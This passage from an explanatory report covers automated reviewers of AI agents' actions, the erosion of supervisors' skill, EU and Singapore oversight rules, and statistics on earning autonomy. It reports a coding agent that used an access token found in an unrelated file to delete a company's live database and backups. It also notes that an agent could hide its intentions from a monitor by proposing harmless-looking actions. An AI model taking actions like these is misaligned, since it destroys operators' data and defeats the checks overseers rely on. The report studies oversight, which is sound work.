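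That is no longer the case. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start with automated review from version 2.1.283, on every plan and with every provider. Anthropic's change log shows that this version was out by early November 2026. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law still start with manual approval. Administrators in other organisations can turn automated review off, and users who had already chosen another mode keep it.

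Automated review is spreading beyond coding. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company said it would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them. OpenAI offers its reviewer as a setting. By the end of April, it accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed.

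Some companies adopted automated review before they had to. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful.

The blocks could also almost all be false alarms. At the original false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one block. Gusto would have to look at the blocked actions to find out whether the reviewer was preventing harm.

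Anthropic also reports that users of automated review on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The most active developers may have been the first to switch, so the reviewer isn't necessarily the cause. But even a smaller gain would give companies a reason besides safety to adopt automated review.

### What the person now has to trust

Automated review lets an agent continue while the developer is away, which manual approval doesn't, but the agent can't continue without the reviewer. If Anthropic's servers fail to return a verdict on an action they are supposed to check, Claude Code blocks the action. By the test from the invoice example, the reviewer is now in the loop and the developer is on the loop, so she has to trust the reviewer with decisions she used to make.

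She also has to trust the policy the reviewer applies. In Claude Code, the vendor writes the basic rules, and the customer can add exceptions, actions to block, and places the agent may send data. OpenAI publishes its default policy, and companies can replace part of it with their own. If a company wrongly lists a storage service as trusted, the reviewer becomes less safe even though the model hasn't changed.

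These policies also mostly cover software risks, such as deleted files, leaked passwords and changes to live systems. If the invoice company put a reviewer in front of its payment agent, a default policy would probably not include a rule about suppliers' bank accounts, and the payment would look like an ordinary one that the company had asked for. The company would have to write the rule and give the reviewer access to the supplier's file. For a check this simple, it would do better to use ordinary software that compares the two account numbers and gives the same answer every time. Anthropic similarly advises developers who need a guarantee to set a fixed rule. The reviewer takes account of an instruction such as "don't push" in the conversation, but that message may be lost when the software shortens the conversation.

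The vendor can change the policy, too. Anthropic's documentation lists several kinds of action that the reviewer blocks only from a certain version onwards. Those changes made the reviewer stricter, but an update also introduced the timer on questions. A developer's experience with last month's version is therefore only partial evidence of how this month's will behave.

The reviewer's independence from the agent is harder to judge. Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the roles because an agent trained to complete tasks may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. A model whose only job is to judge the action doesn't have that incentive. However, it may still make the same mistakes as the agent. OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. Anthropic's is usually another Claude model, and can sometimes be the same model that is doing the work.

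An agent and the model that reviews its actions may misread an instruction in the same way if both come from the same company. Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions because it misunderstood what the user wanted. A reviewer that catches 89% of harmful actions, whatever their cause, would miss about one of them, but a reviewer that shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the cases would miss at least five. None of the published catch rates separates cases where both models misread the instruction from cases where only the agent did.

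Trębacz and colleagues also say that their reviewer does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could propose actions that look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

A developer also notices the reviewer's false alarms more easily than its misses. A false alarm can delay her work, and Claude Code notifies her of the block. When the reviewer approves something harmful, she sees nothing unless someone discovers the damage. The reviewer will therefore tend to seem overcautious to her, even if it misses a tenth of the harmful actions. To measure the real miss rate, a company has to have people examine a sample of approved actions, or plant harmless test commands that look dangerous and count how many the reviewer approves.

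## What human supervisors need: skill, authority and a legal duty they can meet

A company that checks a sample of the actions an automated reviewer has approved needs someone who can recognise a harmful one. This person needs to know the work and have the time and authority to act on what they find. Their knowledge may fade if an agent does most of the work.

### The argument that supervision erodes skill

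Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. A supervisor must understand the task, keep track of what the agent is doing and question its choices. People keep these abilities by using them, and they use them less when an agent does the work. This leaves supervisors least prepared for rare and unfamiliar failures, when the company needs them most. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer" and present it as Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to AI agents.

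Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that they consider a risk but have not observed. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions, including approvals. If tired supervisors approve plans that read smoothly, training may reward smooth plans over plans that are easy to check, which would make the next supervisor's job harder.

The paper argues for a position using other people's studies, which support some steps of its argument better than others. The experiments on monitoring provide good evidence that attention falls when automation is usually right. The evidence on skill mostly concerns people who used AI to do a task, which is different from supervising an agent. Supervising can also give people practice. In the programming study with silent defects, people fixed more defects after learning how they had done on earlier ones. A supervisor might therefore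 get better at finding an agent's errors while getting worse at doing the work herself.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish that the supervisor's abilities decline. Establishing that would require measuring the same people with and without AI.

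### Experienced doctors working without AI

Medicine has the most direct measurements. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

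Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study compares detection rates before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it only determined who had AI after the introduction. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

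The study did not adjust for how busy the doctors were. It counted 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they had more work, rather than because of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

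*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this Polish study. A later Norwegian trial tested for skill loss differently. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

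| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. But the range of plausible results for this group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

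Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may still have been able to find adenomas but got used to searching less actively. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Such a habit would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and a company might correct it much faster. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean they never relied on the software and so lost little when it was removed.

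### Beginners who never learn the work

People who use AI from the start of their working lives may never gain the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to PPC Land, the 52 participants then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. Those who had AI help averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, not 17% lower as news reports say.

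The AI group did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, skills that a supervisor of a coding agent needs. They learned less without finishing significantly faster on average.

How developers used the AI seems to have affected their scores. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Developers were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but they chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn. The experiment also covered only one library and a small group of mostly junior developers, and it can't show whether the gap would persist after months of work.

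Two other studies fit this pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, and people asked more often when help was easier to get. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two major competitions. Perhaps the competitors used AI to support their practice, while other users let it replace theirs.

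For a company, losing a skill and never gaining it are different problems. A clerk who paid invoices by hand for ten years before the agent arrived may get rusty but can probably recover with practice, while a clerk hired afterwards never learned to do the work by hand. The company may not notice this gap for years, because its first supervisors all learned the work before they had to supervise it.

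*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why AI's effect on learning is hard to detect. Data on AI use at work mostly reflect how well people apply skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people gain new ones, but only on a small scale. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. But the experiments show that good results with AI can hide how little someone has learned, which is reason enough for a company to worry about its trainees.

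### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that companies rotate people between assisted and unassisted work. They test neither proposal. The Polish study provides some evidence, because 648 of the 1,382 examinations after AI was introduced (47%) were done without it, so the doctors were in effect already rotating. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, practising without it almost half the time did not prevent this. Doctors who used AI every day might have lost more, but the study included none.

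Practice may work better for a trainee, who needs to learn the task before she can judge someone else's attempt. The invoice company could have each new clerk process invoices by hand for her first few months. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who coded by hand learned more, which supports this approach, but they did not test whether those developers became better supervisors.

Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether supervisors catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that a missed one should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that planted errors work as a measurement. There is less evidence that they work as training, because practice alone might explain why people in the programming study improved after feedback.

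The company can learn little about one clerk from a few planted errors. It would learn more by pooling all its clerks' results, which would also be fairer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Clerks who expect this may look for planted errors instead of real ones.

Better evidence supports training people on automation errors and having them decide before they see the AI's suggestion, but only as remedies for over-reliance. The experiments that tested these methods did not measure whether people kept their skills.

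### Authority to stop the agent

A skilled supervisor can still fail if her job gives her no real chance to object. She needs enough time to check the AI's work, the evidence that would reveal an error, a working way to stop a wrong action, and an employer who does not punish her for stopping it. Many firms already lack a reliable way to stop AI, since only 23% of the executives polled by HFS Research said they could routinely keep it from taking a wrong action.

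A company can penalise careful checking without meaning to. Suppose 50 suppliers change their bank account in a year, and one of those changes is fraudulent. If the clerk phones every supplier on the number in its file, at ten minutes a call, she spends just over eight hours and saves the company €4,800. The calls are well worth it to the company, but if her manager judges her by how many invoices she clears per hour, they count against her, and 49 of the 50 only delay a payment and perhaps annoy a supplier. She then has good reason to click "approve" without calling, even if she knows the calls benefit the company.

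Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keeping supervision separate from any role that benefits when the AI's work is approved. At the invoice company, the clerk's target would then allow time for the phone calls, and the manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings would not decide whether to pause the agent.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a supervisor without such authority. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person closest to a failure may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who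 had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

The clerk who approves the fraudulent €4,800 payment is in a similar position. The log contains her name, the time and her approval, so an investigator can easily conclude that she made the mistake. But the summary she saw left out the changed account number, and other people had decided what it would show and how many payments she had to approve that day. The company can truthfully say that a human authorised the payment, although she had almost no chance of stopping it.

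Sometimes the person does deserve the blame. If the screen had flagged the new account number and she had had time to check it, her approval would have been careless. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what she could see, how long she had and whether she could have refused without trouble. The investigator can't learn any of this from a log that records only her click, so the company should also keep a copy of the screen she saw and a record of how many requests were waiting.

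Organisations can also divide responsibility in advance, as PwC Singapore has done for agents that draft sections of internal reports. Staff review and correct each draft, the team that built the system is responsible for its design and monitoring, and the project owner remains accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight. If the reviewers had no time to read the drafts, both they and the owner would be at fault.

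### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the duty on companies rather than on the individual supervisor. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

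- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it may be enough for an employee to monitor a system and be able to stop it, without approving each action. But for most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

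Being aware of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, because reminders and training did little to reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiments. A provider that only adds a warning about over-reliance will probably prevent few errors. The requirement to make effective oversight possible is much stricter, because a summary that hides the account number would fail it even if the clerk understood automation bias well.

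The rules for high-risk systems cover only certain uses and products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses. The rules also cover AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, but an ordinary invoice agent would not, even if it paid out millions of euros.

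No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Vendors of agents often replace the underlying model, so whether their existing systems come under the rules will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

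The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to AI in general. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. If the invoice company operates in the EU, it has to do this for its clerk, but the AI Act does not require it to give her the time or authority to use what she learns.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

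Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is not binding, but it covers ordinary business agents that Article 14 leaves out.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary, available now |
| Systems covered | High-risk uses and products | AI agents that organisations deploy |
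| Actions that need approval | No general list | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
| Supervisors' skill | Competence and training | Expertise in the work, and training to keep core skills |
| Checks on supervisors | No specific test | Regular audits, including override rates and response times |

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so it recommends choosing which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones like payments. It also recommends that the software refuse an action by default if the supervisor can't be reached.

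The framework deals with loss of skill more directly than the AI Act does. It warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, which could leave a company with nobody able to do the work by hand when an agent fails. It tells organisations to identify the core abilities each job needs and to give people enough training and real work to keep them. This addresses both clerks whose skills fade from disuse and those who never learned the work.

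IMDA's advice on auditing supervisors is less convincing. It suggests that a low override rate may indicate thoughtless approval, and that a short response time may indicate fatigue or automation bias. But a low override rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate, and an expert may be fast because she knows where to look. IMDA also suggests using data to find people whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, but this would single out the one clerk who phones suppliers, and a careless manager might treat her as the problem. Planting errors to see whether supervisors catch them would give a company better evidence.

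For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking the supervisor for a written justification before she approves or rejects. Asking for it in both cases matters because, in the emissions experiment, requiring extra typing only for rejections made people object less often.

### Rules that make weak supervision look safe

The researcher Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight at all in rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore do harm, in his view, because they make it acceptable to use a faulty or controversial system as long as a person is nominally in charge. They also let the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to that person, so a legal duty of oversight can create moral crumple zones.

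Much of the evidence on approval and monitoring supports Green's first claim. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that governance frameworks describe what supervisors must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. Dropping the requirement for human supervision would not solve this, because a company could then run the same faulty system with nobody able to stop it. Even an inattentive supervisor can halt an agent once a failure becomes obvious.

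The best reply to Green is that Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, not just a person's presence. Evidence that people can't oversee a system effectively would therefore be a reason to keep it off the market. Read this way, the law could prevent the false reassurance that worries Green. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't say how a provider must show that oversight works. If regulators accept a stop button and a training certificate as proof, the law will give that false reassurance.

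His own proposal would help close this gap. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so and provide evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead. Private companies could adopt the evidence requirement without waiting for a law. The invoice company could plant altered account numbers among its payments and count how many its clerks stop. If they stopped one in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the company could no longer describe their approval as its protection against fraud. It would have to give them better information or have software compare the account numbers.

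## How organisations decide when to extend or withdraw autonomy

A company whose clerks catch few altered invoices can pay for more careful review, replace the review with another check, or stop reviewing. The right choice depends on how much an error costs and how often people catch one.

### When human review pays for itself

Reviewing an action is worth the money if:

chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of the review

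In an illustrative example, an American company uses a similar invoice agent, and 0.5% of the payments it proposes are harmful. Each harmful payment costs the company $4,000, and each review costs $3 of a clerk's time. Without review, the company loses an average of $20 per invoice. A clerk who catches half of the harmful payments saves it $10 per invoice, more than three times the cost of the review. If she catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she saves $2.72, which is less than the review costs. Review breaks even when she catches 15% of harmful payments.

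*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a more general version of this rule. It replaces the catch rate with the error rate after review, which includes any errors the reviewer adds, such as by changing a correct number. In this example, review is worthwhile if fewer than 0.425% of payments are harmful afterwards.

The simple rule also leaves out false alarms. If the clerk wrongly stops 2% of good payments and each mistake costs $20 to sort out, the average cost of a review rises to about $3.40, and she has to catch 17% of the harmful payments to break even.

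If the catch rate is below break-even, this particular review costs more than it saves, but the totals show that the agent may still be unsafe to leave alone. The software in the last row is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Checking, per invoice | Expected loss, per invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Clerk who catches 13.6% | $3.00 | $17.28 | $20.28 |
| Clerk who catches 50% | $3.00 | $10.00 | $13.00 |
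| Software that catches 80% | $0.10 | $4.00 | $4.10 |

Dropping the weak review saves 28 cents per invoice, but the company still loses $20 per invoice to errors and fraud. A better check saves far more. The company should also ask whether the agent should pay invoices at all. If paying by hand cost $8 more per invoice in labour but lost only $5 to errors and fraud, it would cost $7 less than using the unchecked agent.

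*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of actions to leave unreviewed when mistakes can spread from one action to the next. The expected cost per action is:

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the unreviewed share, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. When h is about a third of c, the cheapest policy in the book's example leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. That share falls to 8% when h is 80% of c, and to zero when h is larger than c.

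By this formula, the American company should review every invoice, since $20 is well above $3. But with a clerk who catches 13.6%, doing so would lose money. The formula fails here because it assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, so a company should measure its catch rate before using the formula.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review may have given better signals about which answers to check.

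### Making errors cheaper

A company can also reduce the loss from each error. If it held all payments until the evening and recovered three quarters of the money that would otherwise be lost, the average loss would fall from $4,000 to $1,000. The clerk who catches half of the harmful payments would save only $2.50 per invoice, less than the $3 the clerk costs. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the error in time. The company could, for instance, automatically message the supplier's old contact address whenever an account number changes.

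Some actions are much easier to undo than others. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a tool from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of files, databases and settings so customers can reverse an agent's changes. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, warns that bank transfers and actions outside the company's own systems are harder to reverse. The consultant CJ Combs added a second agent for a cleaning company that puts new records in a temporary store first, because the company's original agent might overwrite good records.

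The review rule uses averages, which can obscure large losses on a single day. If a faulty update made the agent misread the account number on 200 invoices of $4,000 each in one afternoon, the company could lose $800,000. A daily limit of $20,000 on payments to new or changed accounts would cap that loss, even if nobody had foreseen the fault.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had not limited what its coding agent could delete. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that the agent ran into a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which erased the company's live database and the backups. The founder was still restoring service thirty hours later.

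Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* blames the deletion on how people had set up the systems. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but the hosting company, Railway, gave every token full permissions. Railway also kept the backups with the live data and carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. It has since added a delay before deletions. A token with fewer permissions or a separate backup would have limited the damage however the agent behaved.

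### How much a clean record proves

A manager might propose to stop reviewing once the agent has handled 300 invoices without a mistake. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If n independent cases contain no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 invoices, the limit is about 1%. An agent with that error rate would lose the American company $40 per invoice, twice as much as in the example. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases, or 2,995 by Lonkar's exact calculation.

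The company can use the review rule to work out how long a record it needs. If a harmful payment costs the company $4,000 and a review costs $3, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth paying for when fewer than 0.075% of payments are harmful. Ruling out a higher rate takes almost 4,000 invoices in a row without a harmful payment, or about ten weeks at 400 a week.

Good agents will often fail such a test. An agent that errs on 0.05% of invoices, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 2,995 without an error. If it makes one error, the company needs about 4,700 invoices in total to rule out a 0.1% error rate. Restarting the count after each error until the agent has a clean run would not be a fair test, because a worse agent would eventually pass too.

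Lonkar also warns against judging an agent by an overall score, since good results on unimportant fields can hide errors in amounts or account numbers. Each critical field needs its own error limit. To be 95% confident about five limits together, a company could require 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of clean cases needed for a 0.1% limit to about 4,600.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, but invoices from the same supplier are not. In the extreme case, the agent either always reads a supplier's layout correctly or never does. Three thousand clean invoices from 60 suppliers would then count as only 60 trials, and up to about 5% of new suppliers could still cause errors.

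Undetected errors make the record even less reliable as evidence. Suppose the company notices one error in ten. If it notices none in 3,000 invoices, it can conclude only that fewer than 0.1% contain an error it would notice, so the true error rate could be as high as 1%.

A record also applies only to the work it covers. Four thousand clean payments to regular suppliers are little evidence of how the agent will handle refunds or a foreign supplier's first invoice. Even if the work stays the same, the record can become outdated because the agent's model, prompt or tools may change. Lonkar recommends that a company requalify the system after any of these changes, or after a change to the threshold for sending cases to a person. If the vendor updated the model every two months, a company that required ten weeks of clean invoices would never meet its requirement, because each update would restart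 the count.

An organisation that uses AI to pay invoices could save time by keeping old invoices with known answers and testing each new version on them before it pays anyone. This would show whether the update had broken something that used to work, but not how the new version handles cases unlike the old ones.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent doesn't change. For example, if fraudsters discovered that the invoice agent never compares account numbers, they would send more altered invoices, and the agent's good record from the previous year would no longer apply.

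### Audits, planted errors and trial runs

Few companies can carefully check every action for ten weeks, so most will have to rely on samples. Suppose an agent made 20 errors last month, and an auditor checks a random 10% of its work and catches 40% of the errors she sees. She has a 4% chance of finding any particular error, and the chance that she finds at least one of the 20 is:

1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56%

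She would therefore report a clean month 44% of the time. Either doubling the sample or doubling her catch rate to 80% would raise her chance of finding an error to 81%. Showing her each account number beside the one on file may cost the company less than paying her to check twice as many invoices.

The company could also choose the sample by risk. If the riskiest 10% of payments contained half of the errors, an auditor who checked all of those payments would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one error, even if she had only a 40% chance of catching each one. She should still check some other payments at random, because the company may be wrong about which payments are risky.

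Finding an error is easier than estimating how many there are. If the random audit finds one error, the best single guess is that there are 25, since the audit catches one in 25 on average. But the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to more than 100.

To interpret an audit, the company needs to know what share of errors the auditor catches, which it can measure by planting ("seeding") errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting made-up failures and replays of earlier near misses into the work people approve. For real past cases, experts take plenty of time to establish the right answer, and the company then compares it with what supervisors decide under their normal workload.

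An organisation that seeds too few errors can't tell whether review is worth its cost. If the American company planted ten altered invoices and its clerks caught four, their true catch rate could be from about 12% to 74%. Review would then be worth between $2.40 and $14.80 per invoice, so it might or might not cover its $3 cost. If they caught 20 of 50, the range would narrow to about 26% to 55%, and review would cover its cost even at 26%.

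The planted invoices must be about as hard to spot as real fraud, and the software must block the payment if a clerk approves one. Planting many of them may put clerks on alert and make their catch rate look better than it is.

In a trial run, often called shadow mode, the company records the agent's decisions without carrying them out. For example, a clerk pays each invoice as before, and the company compares her payment with the one the agent would have made. The clerk decides without seeing the agent's decision, which she can't do when her job is to approve it. Lonkar recommends starting in this mode, then having people check the agent's output before it takes effect, and only later letting the agent handle a few low-risk fields alone.

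Someone has to investigate each disagreement between the two to find out who was right, and even when they agree, both may have missed the same fraud. A trial also can't reproduce everything that happens once the agent acts. Meta copies live traffic to a test system before it releases new software, but *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) acknowledges that such a system never perfectly matches the real one and treats it as a low-effort way to find obvious defects. Meta then releases the change to a few machines and expands from there. An invoice agent in a trial never has to deal with a supplier's reply to a payment it made by mistake, so the company should likewise start by letting it make a few small, recoverable payments.

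### The principle of earned autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report's principle on human oversight is that agents should earn additional autonomy by demonstrating reliability rather than receive it by default. Developers should use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. The organisation using the agent sets the conditions for expanding or restricting its autonomy.

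The principle leaves the hardest decisions open. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate, a required number of cases, or the minimum share of errors that the people checking must catch. It also doesn't specify how much of an agent's record still counts after a model update, or how bad a failure has to be before the agent loses autonomy. These thresholds should differ between a payment agent and one that sorts photographs, so a general principle could hardly set them. But without them, a company could claim that its agent had earned autonomy after 300 invoices that nobody had checked carefully. The companion report acknowledges that governance lags behind the way organisations now grant and adjust autonomy.

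Two proposals describe part of the procedure. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent autonomy separately for each skill, starting with observation only. The agent moves up when there is evidence of competence and a person has authorised the step on record, and it moves down automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and lists the evidence an agent needs for each level and type of task. An agent drops back if, for example, a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its threshold. Several of these criteria refer to a "target" without giving a value, so an organisation would still have to choose the numbers.

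It makes sense for a company to withdraw autonomy on weaker evidence than it needs to extend it, because unnecessary review costs less than missed errors. Wrongly putting clerks back on review would waste up to $3 per invoice at the American company, while failing to notice that the error rate had risen to 2% would lose it $80 per invoice. The company might therefore restore review whenever an auditor finds two errors in 100 randomly chosen invoices. With a true error rate of 0.1%, that would happen in only about one in 200 samples.

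*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, partly because a person who reviews a copilot's output acts as a backstop. That is reasonable only to the extent that the person catches errors.

### How Meta extended automatic approval

As AI increased the amount of code Meta's developers produced, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into Meta's code.

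For changes written by AI, RADAR first applies fixed rules, such as excluding code subject to financial reporting law. A statistical model then ranks each change by its risk of causing an incident, and a language model reviews the code. A change must pass all three checks to be approved, and a person can still reject it during a set waiting period.

Meta's AI coding tool follows runbooks, each a set of preset instructions for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. Each runbook must qualify for automatic approval separately. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and completed a minimum number of changes. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can make per day and permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents.

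The same 60 days can provide very different amounts of evidence because the daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes. At 10 a day, a runbook would make 600 changes, and an incident-free record would rule out only incident rates above 0.5%. At 2,000 a day, it would make 120,000 changes, and an incident-free record would rule out rates above 0.0025%. Both figures assume that changes fail independently and that Meta traces every incident to its cause.

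Meta later relaxed the risk limit so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents a fiftieth as often.

Meta sent RADAR the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these comparisons don't establish that it is a better reviewer than a person. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of the incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about one thirteenth the rate of the riskiest 10%, whoever reviewed them. The rates in the comparisons also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including those it did not approve.

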